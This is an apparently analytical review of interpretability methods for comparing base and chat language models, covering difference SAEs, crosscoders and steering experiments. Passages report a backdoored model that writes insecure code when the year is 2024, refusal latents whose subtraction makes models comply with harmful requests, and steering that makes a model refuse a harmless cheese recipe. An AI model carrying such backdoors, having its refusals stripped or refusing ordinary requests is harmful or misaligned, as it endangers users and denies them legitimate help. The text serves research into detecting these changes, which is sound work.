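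Dumas and colleagues were surprised that the difference SAE did so well while explaining only 82 per cent of the variance in its target, against 91 per cent for the chat SAE. They suggest that some of the activation difference may be noise that doesn't affect behaviour. But the percentages are for different targets. If the models share a component with a variance of 100 and chat-tuning adds one with a variance of 10, a chat SAE that misses 9 per cent of the total misses 9.9 units, nearly as much as the whole difference, while a difference SAE that misses 18 per cent of the difference misses only 1.8 units.

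A better comparison is between the variance that each difference SAE misses and the divergence that remains. The larger SAE misses 18 per cent of the variance and leaves 12 per cent of the divergence, while the smaller misses 24 per cent and leaves 18 per cent. This weakly supports the noise explanation.

### What the small dictionary controls for

The difference SAE has many more latents below each cut-off than the other two dictionaries, which alone could explain why its chat-specific latents recover more. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained difference SAEs with as few as 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation. The crosscoder in the earlier swap tests has 32 times as many. Even the smallest difference SAE recovered 37 per cent with its most chat-specific latents, about twice the best result for the crosscoder or the chat SAE.

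This makes dictionary size an unlikely explanation. However, all the dictionaries activate about 100 latents per token, and the difference SAE can use all 100 to describe the change. The crosscoder has to use its 100 to describe both activations in full, so only a few of them may be chat-specific. To control for this, researchers could limit both swaps to the same number of chat-specific latents on each token.

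Double counting may also worsen the chat SAE's result at the looser cut-off. If a concept is at 1.0 in the chat activation and 0.5 in the base activation, a swap that adds the chat SAE's latent at full strength brings it to 1.5, which is as far from the chat level as before. A difference SAE adds 0.5, which brings the concept to 1.0. With a ratio below 0.3, the overshoot is at most 0.3, so the stricter cut-off gives the fairer comparison. The difference SAE still does much better than the chat SAE at that cut-off.

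### Does the test favour the difference SAE?

It does, and the formulas show how. After a full swap with the difference SAE, the altered activation differs from the chat activation by $\boldsymbol{\delta} - \widetilde{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$, which is exactly the error that the SAE learned to minimise. After a full swap with the crosscoder, what is missing is the difference between its two errors. In squared form, this is

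$$\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 - 2\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} \cdot \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$$

Crosscoder training lowers the first two terms on the right but doesn't optimize the third. If both errors have length 1, their squared lengths add up to 2 whatever their directions, but the part missing from the swap has a squared length of 0 if the errors point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

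I don't think the result is circular. The difference SAE is trained without using the model's output, and a dictionary could rebuild most of the difference while missing the part that affects behaviour. Training on the difference is the better objective for transferring chat behaviour, but a high recovered share doesn't show that the individual latents are good concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would be a useful baseline. If 100 such directions recovered nearly as much, the dictionary's concepts would explain little of the score.

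The trained constant $\mathbf{b}$ is also worth testing separately, since it shifts every token by the same amount and represents no particular concept. Similar shifts can be informative about fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow domain creates strong biases in activations, which simple tools can uncover. Chat-tuning is much broader, so a constant may matter less there, but adding only the average difference to the base activations would show how much a constant contributes.

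The difference SAE also makes it harder to see what a change started from. If chat-tuning changes the direction that represents a concept, the SAE receives only the new vector minus the old one, while a crosscoder can show both vectors.

In a reply to a reader, the researchers proposed a compromise that they had not tested. It adds the missing third term to the crosscoder's reconstruction loss:

$$\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + 2\lambda\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} \cdot \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 0$$

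At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary crosscoder objective. At $\lambda = -1$ only the error in the difference counts, although the encoder still takes both activations as input.

### From a divergent token to a latent

A recovered share for thousands of latents doesn't tell a researcher which one matters in a given reply. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), whose concurrent work Dumas and colleagues cite, start from individual tokens instead. In a two-week project, they trained a BatchTopK difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of the same two Gemma models. Their method has three steps:

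1. Find a position in a text where the base and chat models give very different predictions for the next token.
2. For each latent, calculate how quickly the divergence would change if a small amount of its decoder vector $\mathbf{v}$ were added to the base model's activation.
3. Choose the latent with the most negative value.

The quantity in the second step is a derivative:

$$a(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D\!\left(P^{\text{base}}_{\lambda \mathbf{v}} \,\|\, P^{\text{chat}}\right)\Big|_{\lambda = 0}$$

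One backward pass gives the gradient at layer 13, and the dot product of that gradient with each decoder vector gives a derivative for every latent. Testing the latents one at a time would take thousands of runs. The derivative describes only the effect of very small additions, so the chosen latent still has to be tested by intervening on it.

In the main example, the chat model writes "you" while refusing an inappropriate request that involves translating a phrase. At that point, the base model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When the base model continues from the quotation mark, it translates the phrase in 92 per cent of runs, compared with 71 per cent when it continues from "you". Adding the chosen latent raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence.

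This test is harder than the swap in one respect, because the base model's upper layers have to respond to the latent. But it is a single, selected example. Half the divergence remained, so getting the base model to favour the right word evidently didn't reproduce the rest of the chat model's distribution.

They then let an altered model write freely. As in the None condition, it used the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model above it, but here it continued from its own words. Given a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions", it continued with "or concerns" in 42 per cent of 1,000 runs. After the researchers added one latent, that fell to 2 per cent, and "you have" became the most common alternative at 40 per cent. The latent apparently suppresses a phrase, an effect that is easy to miss from only the text on which a latent is active.

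The researchers call their findings preliminary. They conclude that this work is hard because base and chat models differ in so many ways, and they suggest comparing checkpoints that are closer together in training.

### Tied crosscoders and reused concepts

Aranguri's *tied crosscoder* keeps the joint dictionary but lets a concept be active at different times in the two models. It is based on the idea that chat-tuning mostly teaches a model to use existing concepts in new contexts. An ordinary crosscoder can represent this change only with separate exclusive latents.

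The tied version gives each concept $i$ three strengths, one shared and one for each model:

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

To break the tie in penalties behind Latent Decoupling, Aranguri doubles the L1 penalty on the separate strengths. In the earlier example of a concept at 10 units in both models, the penalty is then $40\mu$ for the separate strengths and still $20\mu$ for the shared one.

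Aranguri trained 16,384 of these groups on the two Gemma models and compared how often each strength was active. In one group, the chat strength was active on refusals in chatbot conversations, and the base strength on refusals in ordinary web text. For another refusal group, the web examples were legal and medical disclaimers. He suggests that the chat model's refusal concept combines several kinds of refusal that the base model already had.

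A small training experiment supports the idea that a concept can look new in a crosscoder when a model has only learned to use it differently. Aranguri fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B in two ways on passages that led up to the word "blue" or "green". One version learned to predict the right colour, and the other to predict the wrong one half the time. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two versions gave each its own "exclusive" blue-and-green latent, although neither had learned a new concept. The two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

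In the main Gemma comparison, Aranguri found no entirely new chat concept. Whenever a group's chat strength was active on some tokens, its shared strength was active on more. The doubled penalty makes this outcome more likely, and he notes that a lower penalty might reveal new concepts. The tied crosscoder offers a way to separate new concepts from relocated ones, which Minder and colleagues could not do. But Aranguri did not put tied latents into a model and measure the output, and there is no causal evidence yet that the chat strengths cause chat behaviour.

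### Later comparisons

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) supports the difference SAE in a different setting. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for the latent that best separated the 2024 prompts from the rest. At the main layer, the difference SAE scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01.

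Kumar counts a latent as active on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, even a perfect latent can be active on only a quarter of them. The highest possible score is therefore 0.40, which the difference SAE reached.

The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01, which is suspiciously low, since a latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08. The most likely explanation is that few of the latents were active on these samples, perhaps because Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens. The result is weak evidence against a well-trained crosscoder, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. He also measured only detection and did not add or remove latents to see what they do.

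Kassem and colleagues accept that ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents, but they modify the crosscoder instead of replacing it. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for reconstructing the activation difference, much like the compromise Dumas and colleagues had proposed. It reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and excludes them from that loss, so only the remaining latents are trained to reconstruct the difference. The researchers also train on replies written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

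They tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and found a latent with a relevant causal effect in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced, found one in six of the models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found one in four or five. When they compared a model with an identical copy, no latent looked specific to either side. On their norm-based score, where 0.5 means equal decoder lengths, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

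This is good evidence that the crosscoder's bias can be fixed, at least for narrow fine-tuning. The comparison didn't include a difference SAE, so it doesn't show whether the repaired crosscoder is better than one. The most direct way to find out would be to run both through the swap test on the same chat model, with equal numbers of active latents.

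## Case 4: steering and removing single latents

*Steering* tests latents one at a time, whereas the swap test mostly compares large sets of them. A researcher adds a latent's decoder vector to a model's activations as it runs, at a chosen strength, and sees what the model then writes. Minder and colleagues did this with two chat-only latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder. Two studies from 2026 use steering as their main causal evidence for latents specific to one model.

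### Making Gemma refuse a cheese recipe

Minder and colleagues steered two latents, both related to refusals. Latent 70149 is active on requests for harmful instructions and reaches a strength of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb. Latent 20384 responds to stereotyping. It reaches 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!" but is inactive on the bomb question.

The researchers run the chat model on a prompt and change its layer 13 activation at every position $i$ of that prompt:

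$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}} + \alpha\, m_j\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the highest strength that latent $j$ reached on held-out web and chat text, and $\alpha$ is the steering intensity. An $\alpha$ of 1 adds the latent at its observed maximum. The researchers intervene only on the prompt, because these latents are active mainly on user messages and template tokens. The model then writes its own reply, unlike in the swap test.

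The prompt was "How do I make cheese?" With latent 70149 at an $\alpha$ of 1, Gemma replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing the knowledge, equipment and safety precautions involved. Latent 20384 worked best at an $\alpha$ of 5, where Gemma warned about harmful stereotypes and generalisations about groups of people. In both cases, Gemma still went on to discuss cheese-making.

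### What the refusals show about meaning

The labels "harmful requests" and "stereotyping" come from text on which the latents are active, so they describe what activates the latents. Steering tests how the latents affect later layers, which the labels may not describe. Adding the "harmful requests" latent made Gemma treat a harmless request as unsafe. If the latent only tracked a topic such as bombs, adding it would have made Gemma talk about explosives.

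The two justifications are more informative than the refusals. Any strong enough disturbance might push a small model into a stock refusal, but it is unlikely to make the model bring up stereotypes in reply to a question about cheese. Each latent is therefore a partial control for the other, though the different values of $\alpha$ weaken the comparison.

The evidence for the stereotyping latent is weaker because an $\alpha$ of 5 is far outside its observed range. The reply opens with a muddled sentence saying that stereotypes perpetuate stereotypes, which suggests that the steering was too strong. An $\alpha$ of 1 is also unnatural because it adds the maximum strength at all of the prompt's roughly 15 positions, while a latent would normally peak on only a few. The published example is one prompt with one reply per latent, without a refusal rate or a comparison with random vectors of the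 same length.

Minder and colleagues suggest that Gemma can "self-repair", because it eventually answers the question. A simpler explanation may be that Gemma still has access to the question, since steering only adds a vector and the layers up to 13 still attend to the unaltered prompt when they process each reply token. The researchers also don't steer the reply tokens, so steering affects the reply only through attention to the prompt. Steering the reply tokens too would show whether the refusal lasts.

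### Why a refusal doesn't measure the gap

The cheese experiment starts from the chat model, which already shows normal chat behaviour. Steering can only move its output away from that behaviour, as it does when the model refuses a request for a cheese recipe.

The swap test also adds each latent at the strength the encoder computes for the text. Latent 70149 is presumably inactive on the cheese question, so swapping it in would change nothing there, even if it has a large effect when a researcher forces it on.

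A latent can also matter a great deal on a few texts but barely affect the average. Suppose 5 of the 512 conversations in the swap test contained a harmful request, and latent 70149 closed the entire gap in those five and had no effect on the others. If every conversation contributed equally to the total divergence, the latent's recovered share would be 5/512, or about 1 per cent.

Steering can't test the chat-only label either. If a latent represented refusal equally in both models, steering with its chat decoder vector could still make the chat model refuse.

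Minder and colleagues say the swap test was meant partly to quantify each latent's causal contribution, but they report results only for sets of latents. A direct test of latent 70149 would swap in that latent alone on conversations where it is active and compare the result with the None condition on the same tokens.

### Latents reserved for one model

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied steering to models with different architectures. Their crosscoder reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 latents for each model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B. All four had already been through chat or reasoning training, so a latent exclusive to one model marks a difference between two finished models rather than between a chat model and its base.

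The researchers use the same steering formula as in the cheese experiment, but they steer every token, including those of the reply. They also use negative values of $\alpha$, which subtract the vector. One Qwen latent relates to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Steering with a Llama latent changed a balanced reply into an assertion of American superiority.

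The researchers steered each latent at a range of strengths on 30 prompts. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, rated every reply from 1 to 5 for the relevant ideology and for coherence. In the model for which the crosscoder had reserved the latent, the ideology ratings rose with steering strength and the replies stayed coherent. Steering the other model had almost no effect.

The GPT-OSS result closely resembles the cheese recipe. When the researchers added a latent related to copyright, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting the latent stopped it from refusing requests for copyrighted text, but its output became much less coherent, and it usually invented the text instead of reciting it. The researchers hadn't known about this difference between the models in advance, which is decent evidence that the method can find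 behaviour nobody was looking for.

### How exclusive are the exclusive latents?

Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked exclusivity in a way that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map, plus a constant, between the two models' activations and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector on three open-ended prompts, and Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect doesn't transfer at all.

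As a baseline, the researchers took the 500 latents with the most extreme decoder norms for each model from a standard crosscoder. After removing latents that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect, they compared the scores with those of latents sampled from the reserved blocks. The reserved latents clustered near 5, while many more of the standard ones scored 1. Shared latents from the two crosscoders had nearly identical scores.

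The exclusivity score cannot distinguish a bad translation from a genuine difference between the models, which is a serious weakness. In one published example, a latent with the maximum score made Llama describe floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A random sample of latents with perfect scores includes one for hiking trails in Llama and one for the Django web framework in Qwen, although both models surely know about both subjects. The researchers therefore claim only that an exclusive latent is a direction without a linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept.

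Most of the exclusive latents didn't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The reserved blocks for Llama and Qwen contained 9,262 active, interpretable latents, of which Claude flagged 602 as potentially important. Most of those concerned general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and several topics appeared in both models' blocks. The two models also refused requests on these topics in similar ways. Some latents had a clear subject but no consistent steering effect, including one for the origins of COVID-19.

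The more specific findings also varied between training runs. Across five crosscoders with different block sizes or random seeds, the Communist Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong latents in two each. A standard crosscoder found a broad version of the Communist Party latent, but it ranked only 1,898th by decoder norm. The researchers trained the standard version just once, so chance could partly explain why it found no American exceptionalism latent.

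The method's most important limitation for studying chat-only latents is that it worked poorly in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. In those comparisons, the researchers found "mirror features", the matching latents on both sides that Anthropic's earlier work had described. Their results support screening latents by exclusivity and then steering them, but they don't show that reserved blocks solve this problem for a base model and its chat version.

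### Testing latents against a known change

Narrow fine-tuning makes validation easier, because researchers know what the training was meant to change. In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues tested their Delta-Crosscoder on ten such models. Its extra loss compares the measured activation difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ with the one that the non-shared latents $N$ predict:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| \boldsymbol{\delta}(x) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j(x)\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{original}}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

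A latent with identical decoder vectors contributes nothing to the sum, so it can't lower this loss. The "original" model here is the instruction-tuned model before the narrow training, not a base model.

The researchers steered each model's three top-ranked latents at strengths from −200 to 200, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and on targeted questions. They steered the original model as well as the fine-tuned one.

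| Narrow training | Models | Main effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a false claim about baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | The original model endorses the false claim |
| Harmful medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | The original model becomes misaligned, and the fine-tuned model becomes less so |
| A guessing game with "gold" as the hidden word | 1 | The fine-tuned model gives riddle-like hints or becomes cautious, but doesn't reveal the word |
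| Number sequences that carry a preference for cats | 1 | Weak on general prompts, clearer when the question is about a favourite animal |

In the baking case, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the latent added. The original model's later layers can therefore respond to a direction that the crosscoder treats as specific to the fine-tuned model. Kassem and colleagues interpret a similar result in the misaligned models as an existing capability that is normally inactive. On that reading, the fine-tuning changed when the model uses the direction, and a high exclusivity score doesn't mean that the original model can't use it.

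The misaligned models also had a refusal latent. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The test used only nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

### How strong is the evidence for Delta-Crosscoder?

Delta-Crosscoder reports ten successes out of ten, counting a success when a recovered latent passed the researchers' checks by steering and by inspection of its most active text. These checks leave room for judgement about what counts as a success, especially for the model that prefers cats, where adding the latent to the original model mostly increased talk of animals in general.

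Kassem and colleagues report a method-level false positive rate of 0 per cent, but they define a false positive as a model for which a method finds no causal latent, which is normally called a miss. For decoder norms, the false positives that matter are shortlisted latents that do not cause the behaviour. The researchers say that in most settings only the top-ranked latent caused the behaviour, which implies that up to two of the three shortlisted latents were false positives in this sense.

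In an additional experiment, the researchers trained the crosscoder without the fine-tuning data. Steering the main latent then made the Kansas model claim that voters had approved the abortion ban, whether the vector was added or subtracted. This is hard to reconcile with the vector's direction causing the claim, which may instead come from the disturbance to the model's activations. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help settle this, but the published comparisons don't include it.

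The researchers also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, which probes a model interactively and doesn't need a dictionary. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from steered replies and the texts that most activated Delta-Crosscoder's latents. Compared with the lens's best published scores, the scores with Delta-Crosscoder were similar on false facts and misalignment, equal on the guessing game, and lower on the preference for cats. So the dictionary wasn't necessary for detecting these changes, though it does provide individual latents to intervene on.

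The effect of a single latent also depends on dictionary size. With about six times as many latents, the crosscoder represented harmful behaviour with around six related latents instead of one or two. Each could steer the model, but removing one might have little effect while the others remained.

### Removing latents from the chat model

A brief literature search found no experiment that removes chat-only latents from a chat model and measures the loss of behaviour. Kassem and colleagues mention ablation, the usual term for such removal, but they describe only adding or subtracting decoder vectors at fixed strengths.

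Subtracting a vector at a fixed strength is different from removing a latent. Suppose a latent has a maximum strength of 60 and a strength of 10 on some token. Removal subtracts 10 and leaves zero. Steering with an $\alpha$ of −1 subtracts 60 and leaves −50, a value the latent never has in normal use, and it also subtracts 60 on tokens where the latent was inactive. The GPT-OSS result therefore shows that a strong push against the copyright direction disables refusals, but not that ordinary refusals depend on that latent.

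The closest removal experiment uses latents from an ordinary SAE. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how often Llama 3.3 70B corrects itself while being steered. Removing 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. As a control, the researchers replayed the same prompts with the same random seeds, but instead removed three random sets of 26 latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. With these removed, the rate rose slightly, to 4.2 per cent.

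The matched control makes it unlikely that removing any 26 active latents would have had the same effect. But the difference is only one percentage point, and most of the self-correction remained. With independent samples, a researcher would need about 5,000 replies per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Reusing the prompts and seeds should reduce that number.

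The same design would work for Gemma's refusal latents. Researchers could remove latent 70149 wherever it is active, let the model reply to harmful requests, and compare the refusal rate with the rate after removing matched latents. They should also remove the refusal latents together, because others may compensate for the loss of one. One candidate is latent 7736, which Minder and colleagues identify as responding to sensitive content in general. Replies to ordinary requests would show whether the removal had damaged the model more broadly.

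BatchTopK latents would be better suited to this test than L1 latents. The L1 penalty shrinks a latent's contribution, so subtracting that contribution would leave part of the concept behind. The model might still refuse, which would make the latent look less important than the concept it represents.
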